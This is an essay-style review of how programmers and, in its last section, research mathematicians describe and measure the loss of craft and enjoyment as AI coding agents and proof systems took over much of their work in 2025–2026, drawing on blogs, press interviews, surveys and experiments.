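The engineers at SoftHouse, a pseudonym, described their losses privately to researchers. Early in 2026, other programmers began describing similar losses on their own blogs, where strangers could argue with them.

### Why the reaction came that winter

AI had been writing code for years, but most experienced developers could still do better by hand. Many say this changed in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog many developers read, wrote that the new models were only a little better but had crossed an invisible line and could now solve much harder problems. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

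Fowler (2026) points out in *November Inflection* that Christmas gave people who had been too busy to try the new models a couple of free weeks to do so. He quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost forty years and wrote his last lines of code late in 2025 without knowing they were the last.

In early February OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, and Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, described something like an existential crisis among software engineers online. That week Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, told investors that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. He said they could use their phones on the way to work to tell Claude Code to fix a bug.

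Programmers had written about this feeling before 2026. James Somers published *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* in The New Yorker in 2023, and an essay by Annie Vella, which Conffab's *Deep Blue* recalls, circulated widely in March 2025. But a senior developer who read those essays could still look at what AI produced and feel safe. Nolan Lawson, for one, thought at the start of 2025 that language models were amusing toys. In January 2026 he estimated in *AI tribalism* that Claude Code wrote about 90% of his code, and two weeks later he published the essay that set off much of the argument. The public reaction probably came then because the change had reached people who had both a lot of craft to lose and an audience.

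### Lawson's argument

Lawson's *We mourn our craft* addresses programmers in their forties. He expects them to miss authorship, the feeling of shaping code like clay, and finally fixing a bug at two in the morning. He compares the work that replaces these to an airport security guard's, because the programmer inspects the AI's code for anything dangerous. He also resents that AI companies used his code and blog posts without asking.

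Lawson argues against refusing to use AI. He says it writes better code than he or his readers can, and that anyone who doubts this need only wait six months. He thinks it is fine for a senior developer to refuse on principle, especially close to retirement. But he predicts that a manager will eventually ask why that developer earns twice as much as younger colleagues who use AI and produce ten times the code. He expects people with a mortgage and a family to give in.

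A tenth of the code is not necessarily a tenth of the value, and Lawson has no measurements. Other writers support his account of how employers behave. Haldar, who has hired software engineers for a decade, writes in *Confessions of an AI Hype-Bro* that scepticism about AI tools would now be a "giant red flag" in a candidate, though he would keep an open mind. In *Stack Underflow*, published in The New Atlantis, an engineer says that managers at big technology companies tell engineers to adopt AI, and interprets this as a warning about their jobs.

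Lawson does not predict mass unemployment. In his essay, those who refuse AI risk losing their jobs, and those who adopt it keep their houses. A reader named Derek Frederick doubted this because he thought companies might stop paying people to inspect code after a year or so without incidents. He said he mourned harder for his family's future than for the craft. Lawson told another reader that he had no idea what would follow a reshuffling of job titles. He therefore neither promises programmers economic security nor rules it out, and the loss he describes would remain even if they had it.

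### Readers who said it was not inevitable

Some readers disputed that AI wrote better code than they did. One argued that if it did, he would approve its work without looking, but he had to check it closely. Lawson answered that AI could do the checking too. He said he had repeatedly set agents to look for bugs, security holes and slow code, and it had worked every time. Events since then have mostly supported his view of code quality. Even Paul Ford, who argued in September 2026 that cutting-edge software still needs people thinking together, wrote in a column Willison quotes that AI can write very good software.

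George Dorn's objection was stronger because it did not depend on the code being bad. He had written by hand only about 1% of the code he had submitted in the previous six months, and he worked at a start-up that investors had funded for its AI plans. But he thought the tools might become too expensive once investors stopped subsidising them, that companies were accumulating badly organised code they would later struggle to change, and that voters might demand regulation when their electricity bills rose. Lawson agreed with a lot of this and said regulation was perhaps the only thing that could stop the change. None of these things had stopped it by the end of 2026, though that does not show that none could have.

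Other critics accepted that the tools worked but objected to Lawson's resigned attitude. *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft*, by an open-source maintainer, argues that programmers should direct their grief at whatever forces them to use tools they don't want. In *The five stages of losing our craft*, Andrew Murphy, who coaches engineering managers, calls Lawson's attitude a choice to be a passenger. Lawson partly conceded this, saying that the happiest engineers he knew had mastered the new tools and built their own systems with them.

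A few people do refuse to use AI. Chad Whitacre, who had spent years trying to find sustainable funding for open-source software, announced in May 2026 that he was leaving the technology industry. He had used Claude Code for more than twelve hours a day for three days and found it intoxicating, which was part of what alarmed him. His case fits Lawson's argument fairly well, since he refused AI by giving up his career.

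### AI as another compiler

The most common reply to programmers who mourn the change is that programmers have been through this before. Early programmers wrote assembly language, which spells out each instruction for the processor. Compilers then let them write in a more readable language, such as C, and translated it into those instructions. Most programmers stopped writing assembly, and few now miss it. Rizvi-Martel (2026) writes in *Agentic Coding* that the resistance to AI agents is much like the mistrust that greeted earlier tools of this kind.

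Scott Hanselman's *Is the craft dead?* (2026) appeared the day after Lawson's essay. Hanselman has programmed for money for 35 years and works for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. He says that software is still hard and that taste and judgement keep their value, but that typing speed no longer holds programmers back. The furniture might be different, but "we're still interior designers". Lawson could agree and still grieve, because a cabinet-maker who becomes an interior designer may have plenty of work but no longer make cabinets.

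In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, the writer and software entrepreneur Anil Dash (2026) compares coding agents to compilers in more detail. Experienced programmers used to inspect the assembly code their compilers produced, then learned to trust it and stopped looking. He expects some teams to treat all code this way. People would write the specification, give the AI background information, pay for enough attempts that some could fail, and require tests, including tests by a named person who answers for the result, but nobody would read the code. Dash expects elegant hand-written code to become a speciality, as hand-tuned assembly did, and says that accepting this will involve some grieving.

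One test of the comparison is what a programmer still decides. Suppose Ilse's company wants to refund customers it has charged twice. If she writes the rule in C, the compiler chooses the processor instructions, but she first has to decide what "charged twice" means. Two equal payments from one card within a minute might be an error, or the customer might have bought a second coffee. If she asks an agent to refund double charges, it will choose a definition, perhaps without telling her, and decide what happens when a refund fails.

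| Decision | Assembly by hand | C with a compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software is for | People | People | People |
| What to do in unusual cases | Programmer | Programmer | Agent, unless the programmer specifies it |
| How to organise the steps and data | Programmer | Programmer | Mostly the agent |
| Which processor instructions to use | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler |

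Ilse could take the decisions back by writing a longer instruction that covers every case, but writing it all out would be much of the work of writing the program. She could also write tests, as Dash suggests, which would catch only the problems somebody had thought of. Both need judgement, so Hanselman is right that a skilled job remains. But unlike compilers, the agent has taken over the work in the two middle rows of the table, where programmers did most of their puzzle-solving.

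The survey by Mali and colleagues found something similar in a small, self-selected sample. Respondents still worked on algorithms and tests when they used AI, and the average differences in the core activities of producing code were fairly small. But designing code, searching documentation, debugging and reviewing code mattered less with AI. People who compare AI to a compiler expect design to be among the things programmers keep.

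A commenter on the programmer Avdi's blog raises another difference, that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. Someone who asks an agent for the same program twice may get two programs that behave differently. That is a nuisance, but it matters less than who makes the decisions, because an agent that gave identical answers every time would still be deciding for Ilse what counts as a double charge.

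Programmers who have lived through several changes of tools disagree about whether AI is different. Randall, in *I Started Programming When I Was 7*, says that in every earlier change he applied what he already knew to something new, but now he does the same job "with the interesting bits hollowed out". Yet he laughs at a young developer who complained of no longer knowing what was going on, because modern web programming already rested on layers that few of its users understood. He thinks he lost the feeling of understanding a whole machine long before AI. Haldar objects to the speed of the change, saying that earlier ones took a decade or more, so people could learn as they went, but that anyone whose expectations are four months old is now out of date.

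The engineer in The New Atlantis, after more than a decade of coding, tried a programming test and could not build a tree, a standard way of organising data, in Java. The engineer could still have explained the solution to a student. This skill atrophy matters because engineers still have to correct agents, whereas Python programmers could forget assembly without suffering for it because they rarely had to correct a compiler. If agents become as reliable as compilers, forgetting how to code will matter less at work.

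### Writers who welcomed the change

Some writers enjoy programming with AI. David Crawshaw, whom Willison quotes, is having more fun programming than ever because so many of the programs he never had time to write now exist. Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes software for live theatre, had been at least gently sceptical of AI for two years. Then he used Claude Code to build a lighting-design application for an audience of three people. That took a few days, and he could never have justified the time to write it by hand. He still thinks it is awful to release code nobody understands.

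In *Coding nostalgia* (2026), a programmer answers Lawson's line about late-night debugging with "I don't miss that." The programmer remembers those nights fondly but attributes the fondness to having been young, and would now rather have spent more of that time with his or her children. Nostalgia for youth may explain some of the mourning among people in their forties and fifties, but it does not explain why readers in their early twenties told Lawson that they were mourning too.

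The same person can also feel both gain and loss. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune that Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, had "never found coding more fun" but felt rather depressed, because a skill he had spent tens of thousands of hours on was becoming a commodity.

Crawshaw, Ashworth and Duca described programs they had chosen to build. An employee like Ilse may save as much time, but her employer decides what she does with it. Accounts from writers who enjoy the change may therefore be accurate about their own work but a poor guide to hers.

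### What reporters heard

Clive Thompson conducted the largest set of interviews, talking to more than 70 software developers for a March 2026 article in The New York Times Magazine. Some worked at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and some were well-known independent figures, including Dash and Willison. In *Coding After Coders*, a post named after the article, Willison (2026) described the general attitude as optimistic. One suggestion was that cheaper software might increase demand for it.

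A few of the developers lamented the end of hand-written code. One, an Apple engineer, said coding can be fun and fulfilling and that having the computer do it "strips you of that". He asked Thompson not to name him, in case he got into trouble for criticising Apple's embrace of AI. Willison concluded that other employees may be keeping quiet too, though it is unknown how many.

Dash told Thompson that AI takes the soulful work away from artists and leaves them the drudgery, but does the reverse for coders. On his own blog the same week, in *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) repeated the quotation but heavily qualified it. He divides coders into a larger, quieter group, who chose coding as a stable and well-paid career, and a smaller, more visible group, who have coded since childhood and code at weekends. He expects the first group to lose jobs, though by June 2026 American payroll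 records showed a marked employment shortfall only among the youngest workers. The second group may well keep working, but in jobs they no longer recognise, and he says that those of them who loved elegant code have "a real grief".

Fortune reported on the sense of loss in January, a month before Lawson's essay. Besides Duca, Goldman quoted Gergely Orosz of The Pragmatic Engineer and Erik Meijer, a former engineering leader at Meta. Meijer thought Claude Code had advanced software engineering further in a few months than 75 years of academic research had. But coding now felt like management to him, so he had gone back to making music on real instruments to experience flow. Goldman expects other office workers to have the same feelings.

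Nolan's February article in Fortune was mostly about how much code AI was writing. The complaint it recorded was exhaustion. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer who is enthusiastic about the tools, described falling asleep suddenly after long sessions with them. Nearly everyone named in the two Fortune articles is a founder, an executive or a well-known commentator. They can speak freely, and many have a business interest in AI looking good.

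### Grief and its stages

Frost points out in *Grief in the AI Age* that people grieve for many things besides the dead, including an identity or a sense of purpose. Lawson's readers used the word for several kinds of loss. A 22-year-old student, who had not worked long enough to miss the old way of programming, mourned the career he had expected. Another reader had once contributed a small improvement to one of Lawson's applications. Lawson corrected the code and gave credit for it, and the reader pointed out that they would never have met if an AI had built the application. Frederick was mourning an income. Economic reassurance would answer him, if he believed it, but it would do little for the student or the contributor.

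Some of what people call grief is closer to dread. The hosts and guests of a technology podcast coined the name "Deep Blue" for developers' gloom about AI and the existential dread it leads to. Deep Blue was also the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Willison remembers watching an AI do the kind of data analysis his own software was meant to help journalists with, and thinking "what was I even for?" Dread is about what may happen, so good news can relieve it, whereas grief is about something already gone.

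The comparison with bereavement can be misleading, because a programmer can still write code by hand at home. Lawson has also kept some authorship. In later posts he says he has given up his own style in code and accepts Claude's habits, but he will not let an AI touch his prose, even to check the spelling.

Murphy and Goldman go further and borrow the five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed them in *On Death and Dying* (1969) after interviewing dying patients, and they later became a popular account of bereavement. The evidence for them is weak even for bereavement. Paul Maciejewski and colleagues (2007) studied 233 bereaved people over the two years after the death. The negative feelings they measured peaked in roughly the order that stage theory predicts, but acceptance was the most common response from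 the beginning, and the strongest negative feeling throughout was yearning, which is not among the five. George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed older people from before their spouse died until eighteen months afterwards, and nearly half never showed much depression.

Neither study was about work, and Murphy's evidence comes from his own coaching. He also treats disagreement as a symptom of grief. In his version, a developer who says that AI writes poor code is in denial, and one who gives it only the boring tasks is bargaining, which he calls perhaps the most intellectually dishonest position. Yet the open-source maintainer gives AI only the boring tasks and is content. Murphy is right that the line between boring and interesting tasks keeps moving, as it has for Anthropic's engineers. But better models and employers' expectations move it, whether or not developers are grieving.

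Murphy's best advice doesn't depend on the stages. He coached a manager who had twice told a senior developer to adopt an AI coding tool, which the developer refused to use. Murphy suggested that she ask the developer what he was afraid of losing. The developer talked for forty-five minutes, about the first program he ever wrote and the night of debugging that made him love the work. He and his manager have not settled what his job will become.

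### What essays and interviews can show

Essays are good at showing what people miss, because the writers choose their own subjects. In October 2026 Willison quoted an obituary for programming by Jeremy Scheff, who misses being paid to solve logic puzzles. Scheff also recalls that because customers needed programmers, programmers could solve problems their own way and set the timetable. A researcher writing a questionnaire about enjoyment might not have thought to ask about this loss of bargaining power.

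The essays cannot show how many people feel this way, and the writers' own guesses conflict. Randall suspects that many developers over 40 share his feelings and keep quiet for fear of seeming to fall behind. Lawson told an enthusiastic reader that enthusiasm was "incredibly common". Dash thinks the people who love the craft are the smaller but more visible group. If he is right, blogs would make programmers seem sadder than they are overall.

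Collecting more essays does not remove the selection bias. In *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, Schwartz went back through about seven months of essays and picked those that resonated. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) is more systematic. It sorts developers' online discussions into themes, including the erosion of craft. One developer asks what use it is to save an hour of writing code, which they like, and then spend it cleaning up after the AI. But the study is about the burden of bad AI output, and developers who were happy with their tools had less reason to join those discussions.

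Interviews can reach people who would never write an essay, but Thompson chose whom to approach, and employees may not speak freely to a reporter.

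## Surveys and experiments that measure enjoyment of work

Essays and interviews have shown what some programmers miss about writing code by hand. Researchers have to survey many people to learn how many feel this way, and compare people who work with AI in different ways to learn whether it is the cause. So far, the large surveys have mostly asked about people's jobs, and the experiments have mostly used tasks that don't require years of training.

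### Large surveys of technology workers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year, and about 49,000 people took part in 2025. When Stack Overflow (2025) asked "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?", 15% of the 36,000 who answered said yes, 21% were not sure and 64% said no, down from 68% a year earlier. The survey also asked "How satisfied are you in your current professional developer role?" Of the 26,622 people who answered, 24.5% were happy, 28.4% were not, and 47.1% chose a middle option labelled "complacent". About 20% had been happy the year before.

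So developers had become less sure of keeping their jobs but somewhat happier in them. Only the satisfaction question could reflect craft loss, and its answers also reflect pay, colleagues and everything else about a job. Stack Overflow thinks the improvement probably came from higher pay. The median salary of front-end developers, for instance, was 24% higher than in 2024. Someone in Dana's position, who got a raise but no longer writes code, could have chosen any of the three answers.

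Stack Overflow also had developers rank what makes them satisfied at work. Autonomy came first, followed by pay, solving real-world problems, and solving challenging problems. The list did not include writing code. Solving real-world problems mainly gives outcome satisfaction and solving challenging ones mainly gives process satisfaction, so developers as a group valued the two about equally.

The survey came before the stronger models of November 2025, and it may also miss the developers whose work had changed most. Stack Overflow finds many of its respondents through its own site, and one engineer in another study reported now taking coding problems to ChatGPT instead. The respondents also differ from year to year, so nobody can tell from the survey whether individual developers became happier.

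The main question in a newer survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), was "How has working with AI shifted how you see yourself as a professional?" The results appeared in Rachitsky's newsletter, which gives advice about products and careers. The respondents included product managers, designers, researchers and founders, so programmers probably make up a smaller share than in Stack Overflow's survey.

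| Answer | Explanation given to respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Can do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined | Role is changing, neither clearly for better nor for worse | 27.4% |
| Destabilized | Less sure where they stand or what is really theirs | 13.9% |
| Diminished | Feel less essential or less valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | None | 3.2% |

Segal and Rachitsky describe a workforce split in two, with one half amplified by AI and the other shaken by it. Their figures support the first part better than the second. Only 18.9% said they felt destabilized or diminished, and the 27.4% who chose "redefined" picked a neutrally worded answer. The two negative answers also combine different losses. A person might be less sure "what's really mine" because an AI wrote it, which is a loss of authorship, or less sure where they stand because they expect to be dismissed.

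Another result from the same survey separates the two losses more clearly. About half the respondents said that AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent. Segal and Rachitsky expected these people to worry more about layoffs, but the correlation between the two answers was only 0.05. (At 0, one answer doesn't help predict the other, and at 1 it predicts it perfectly.) So people can watch AI take over some of their tasks without fearing for their jobs, as Ilse did. The survey doesn't show how many of them missed those tasks, and some were surely glad to lose them.

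Of the respondents, 42.6% said they enjoyed their work very much or extremely, 36.7% moderately, and 20.6% slightly or not at all. One wrote, "I miss feeling smart and having aha moments", while another wrote that product work "has become fun again". The share reporting significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year.

The most common worry about AI was having to do more for the same pay, which 51% chose, and 46% feared an unsustainable pace. Fewer worried about losing their craft, and only 22% worried about losing their job to AI. Economic reassurance doesn't address the concerns of overworked people or of those who mourn their craft, but employers could settle the overworked people's complaint with money or time. The respondents were newsletter readers who chose to answer, so these percentages don't describe technology workers as a whole.

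Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about concentration and work, surveyed more than 300 software developers in the winter of 2025–26 about how AI was changing their jobs. Newport reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most of them had gone from writing their own code to instructing AI agents. This change makes craft loss possible, but Newport does not report how many developers regretted the change or how many feared for their jobs.

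In January, a senior engineer told Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and cut a week's task to two days. Months later he wrote again to say that code from the agent had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened a third time. He now writes most of his code by hand again because he fears losing his job, the same fear that leads some other programmers to give up hand-coding.

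Replies to Newport suggest that survey results depend on when people are asked. A developer who had written to him about loving Claude Code later called that period "the honeymoon phase" and now used agents only for small, low-risk changes. Another found the job increasingly boring and felt like a tool operator. A third, who builds new products with several AI systems checking one another's work, did not understand the complaints of boredom and was having a lot of fun.

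### The same engineers, six months apart

Surveying the same people twice avoids some of these problems. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe of the University of Auckland sent professional software engineers a questionnaire in October 2024 and another in April 2025. They received 158 usable responses to the first and 101 to the second, and 95 people answered both. All participants were using AI coding assistants. They came from 28 countries, and 41% of the first group were in New Zealand.

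Vella and Blincoe asked people whether AI had increased or decreased the time they spent on six tasks, using a five-point scale on which 3 meant no change. By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code. The researchers averaged the ratings for designing, writing and reorganising code as "creation", and those for reviewing, testing and debugging as "verification". Among people who answered both times, creation fell from 2.51 to 2.40 and verification rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the gap between the two ratings doubled from 0.26 to 0.53, which was probably not due to chance.

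Both averages were below 3, which suggests engineers were spending less time making code and less time checking it. Unless they were working less overall, they must have been spending more time on something else. Vella and Blincoe propose that this was "supervisory engineering work", which they divide into directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They think engineers don't always count this as reviewing or testing, because it happens while the code is still taking shape.

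Vella and Blincoe compare supervising an AI with older research on people who supervise machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe point out that engineers who supervise an AI are more active than someone watching dials, because they decide prompt by prompt what to hand over. Supervising an AI may therefore be less dull than the older research would predict, but Vella and Blincoe leave open whether engineers find it satisfying.

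Their other main finding is what they call a productivity-experience paradox. At both dates, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But the share of the matched group who said AI had worsened their mental effort, flow or the speed of feedback on their work grew from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to about 25. By April, flow was a problem for three-quarters of those reporting something worse.

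The evidence that engineers' experience worsened is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. The average rating for flow fell from 3.54 to 3.36, and for mental effort from 3.74 to 3.60. Either fall could be due to chance. Both averages also stayed above 3, so the typical engineer still reported that AI had improved flow and mental effort. Ratings for feedback rose significantly. The jump from 14% to 27% also depends on counting anyone who gave one low rating out of three.

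On the other hand, the study may understate the problem. Engineers who disliked AI enough to stop using it were not eligible, and 40% of the first group did not complete both questionnaires. Some of those who dropped out may have been disillusioned.

The flow question measures only part of what people like Ilse have lost. Vella and Blincoe defined flow as "the extent to which you can work seamlessly and maintain concentration without interruptions", so an engineer who could concentrate well on the AI's code but found it dull would have reported no problem. Their published results do not cover fear of job loss either.

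Vella's position may have influenced the answers slightly. She is a practising software engineer who recruited partly through her professional networks, and her widely read essay on AI and programmers was circulating a month before the second questionnaire. Some respondents may have read it.

### Twenty-two developers at SAP

Charlotte Brandebusemeyer and her colleagues followed 22 California developers at SAP, a German business software company, for four days each. The developers completed test tasks in a meeting room on the first and last days, and in between they did their normal work and kept a diary of it.

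In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 16 of the 22 participants said before the test tasks that they were satisfied or very satisfied with AI tools, and nobody was dissatisfied. They rated AI's help at 4.5 out of 5 for monotonous tasks, 3.6 for enjoyable tasks and 3.3 for creative ones. But ten of them disagreed with the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work", more than disagreed with any other statement.

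Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating parts of the job that developers enjoy, such as hands-on coding. The answers fit that explanation but don't prove it, since someone whose sense of fulfilment had not changed would also disagree with the statement. The researchers also cite a questionnaire study by Ngwenyama and colleagues, which found that GitHub Copilot increased people's satisfaction and sense of flourishing at work.

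The diaries covered 445 tasks. On development tasks, people rated their mental effort at 4.72 out of 7 when they used AI and 4.14 when they didn't, while their ratings of their own productivity hardly differed. In the meeting room, however, both Copilot's suggestions and its chat had made the work feel easier. People may have chosen AI for their harder tasks in daily work, but the researchers doubt this because participants said they used it mainly for routine ones. The developers' choice was also not entirely free, because the researchers had encouraged them to use AI for at least an hour a day, according to an earlier paper on the same study, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich's *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025).

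These developers still did most of the skilled work themselves. They spent about 29% of a typical week writing code, and the AI mainly suggested a few lines at a time or answered questions. One told Brandebusemeyer and colleagues that taking part had made them realize how pleasant it was to have the AI write comments and unit tests. Most programmers would probably give those up gladly, but that doesn't show how they would feel about an agent that writes everything else as well.

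The researchers gave their participants a personality test, but 22 people are too few to explain why Ilse and Pavel react differently. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) also used a personality test in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, with 29 developers at three software companies and then 11 of them about a year later. More agreeable developers had worse experiences with AI at work in the first round and better ones in the second, but with so few people this reversal may be due to chance.

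### Experiments on motivation and satisfaction

These studies can't show that AI caused the feelings they measured, because people or their employers chose whether to use it, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants, whose tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review for a subordinate.

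Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants did one task with ChatGPT and the next without it, while others worked alone throughout. After each task, participants rated how much control they felt, how bored they were, and their intrinsic motivation, meaning how much they wanted to do the task for its own sake. Independent judges scored the quality of what participants wrote.

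People did better work with ChatGPT, but the improvement disappeared when they went back to working alone. They then felt more in control, but less motivated and more bored. Fortune (2025) reports that motivation fell 11% and boredom rose 20%. The two changes may still be similar in size, because the percentages depend on the starting ratings. If average motivation was 5 on a seven-point scale and average boredom was 2.5, each changed by about half a point.

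The ratings that worsened were for work done without AI straight after work done with it, so they don't show that supervising an AI is less enjoyable than doing a task oneself. They might show the opposite, if working alone felt dull only because the previous task had been so easy. The result matters more for people who try to keep up their craft alongside AI, such as the lead engineer at SoftHouse who writes code by hand every morning. If the effect lasts and also occurs in programming, someone who spends the rest of the day with an agent may enjoy coding by hand less.

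It is doubtful whether this result carries over to skilled technical work. Writing Facebook posts doesn't require long training, and few people build a professional identity on it. A programmer returning to hand-coding may feel relief. The experiments also measured feelings minutes after a short task, so they provide little evidence about a change that lasts for years.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, came closer to Ilse's situation by varying how much of the work people kept. Each of the 285 participants, all students, wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group let the AI produce the idea, outline, draft and edits, and could only approve or reject them. Another came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting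 and editing to the AI. The third worked with the AI throughout.

All three groups spent about the same time on the second story, but those who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others. Their average rating for how flexible the process felt fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, with no similar fall in the other groups. In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories and less of a sense of partnership with the AI. One participant felt "super removed from the content of the story".

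This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that people lose something when their role shrinks to approval, but it has limits. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much satisfaction changed in each group, allowing for differences between individuals, the results pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. The students who only approved also produced worse stories, and they may have been disappointed with the stories more than with the process. A newer model would have written better ones. The instructions were also stricter than those in most jobs. These students were forbidden to offer any ideas of their own, while Ilse at least decides what to ask for.

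Every student used AI on the second day, so the experiment compares ways of using it and cannot show how using AI at all affects satisfaction. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity* (2025) addresses that question with 225 students, some of whom did a creative writing task with ChatGPT while a control group did it without. ChatGPT improved the writing but made the experience of writing worse. Students told to write a story may care little about being writers, though, and someone who has chosen the craft could react more strongly or use the tool more selectively.

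### A study of scientists that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for about six months seemed to give economists much better evidence. It described a large American company that had given its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, one group at a time in random order, so that he could compare those who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

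According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the company employed more than 1,000 researchers, and those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper also reported that the AI had taken over more than half of the scientists' work of generating ideas and left them to judge its suggestions. It reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, mainly because they used less of their creativity and skill.

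These scientists had kept their jobs and were producing more, but had lost the part of the work they liked. The paper therefore appeared to measure craft loss in a real workplace, with random assignment. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* recounts that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it. Two prominent MIT economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, praised it. Acemoglu's model of tasks underlies much of the economic argument about automation.

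A computer scientist from outside the university then raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor took their own doubts to MIT, which began a review in early February 2025. The review was confidential, so people went on citing the paper. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists citations in a late-March report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and in a European Central Bank publication dated 1 April.

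On 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Its objection was to the data themselves, including where they came from. MIT said that student privacy laws prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, and it did not explain what was wrong. Only an author could withdraw the paper, and Toner-Rodgers, who was no longer at MIT, had not done so. MIT therefore asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

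Neither the 82% figure nor MIT's decision is therefore evidence of whether AI made scientists less satisfied. Articles may still repeat the claim that research has found a fall in scientists' job satisfaction, without naming the paper. Evidence about scientists now comes mainly from other sources, including Anthropic's interviews and a 2026 survey of young mathematicians.

With the paper gone, no remaining study here combines skilled workers, random assignment over a long period and a question about enjoyment.

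| Study | Who took part | Did researchers decide who used AI, or how? | Question closest to craft loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Developers | No | Satisfaction with the job |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Technology workers | No | Effect of AI on professional identity |
| Vella and Blincoe | Software engineers | No | Effect of AI on flow |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | SAP developers | Only in the test tasks | Whether AI makes work more fulfilling |
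| Wu and colleagues | Online participants | Yes, for short writing tasks | Motivation and boredom on the next task |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Students | Yes, for one story | Satisfaction with the writing process |

In both the field studies and the experiments, people tend to like AI's help with dull tasks and to get less from the work when they are left only to approve its output. But these results are not enough to estimate what percentage of programmers have lost their craft. The closest figures, the 19% who felt destabilized or diminished and the ten of 22 SAP developers, come from different questions put to small or self-selected groups.

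A large employer could still run the missing study. Few companies would keep AI from a random half of their programmers now that so many use it, but a company could vary how they use it, as Hosanagar and Ahn did. Some teams could design and write one part of each project by hand while others handed everything to agents, and the company could ask both groups before and after how much they enjoyed their workdays. This would also test the proposal Alami and colleagues made after their interviews at SoftHouse, that engineers should keep some of the work they value.

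## Mathematicians after AI began to solve open problems

Programmers worked alongside AI for several years before it wrote most of their code. Research mathematicians, whose job is largely to find new proofs, went through a comparable change in about nine months. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, thought mathematics was quite safe because he had not seen an AI produce a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, quoted him and agreed, but warned that things could change quickly.

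In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July another proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In early September AI models solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, after about six weeks' work with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean confirmed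 that the proof was correct before anyone understood how it worked, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese report on young mathematicians.

### Reassurances from established mathematicians

In July, before the largest of these results, mathematicians met in Philadelphia for their congress, held every four years. At a press conference there, a high-school reporter asked the new prizewinners what they would tell students who feared that AI would leave them no place in mathematics. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, said that people would supply new theories and ideas while AI did some of the technical details. He said mathematicians would change what they counted as a detail as AI improved, but "the joy we get from studying math will not change" (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

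Jordan Ellenberg made an earlier version of this argument in his book *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014). He wrote that computers had long done calculations that once counted as research, and that mathematicians had stopped regarding those calculations as mathematics. If machines also took over much of today's research, he argued, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation" and move on to other work. This is the economists' argument about new tasks, applied to mathematics.

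Both versions assume that there will always be harder work that people do better than machines, and that the people who did the old work will like the new work about as much.

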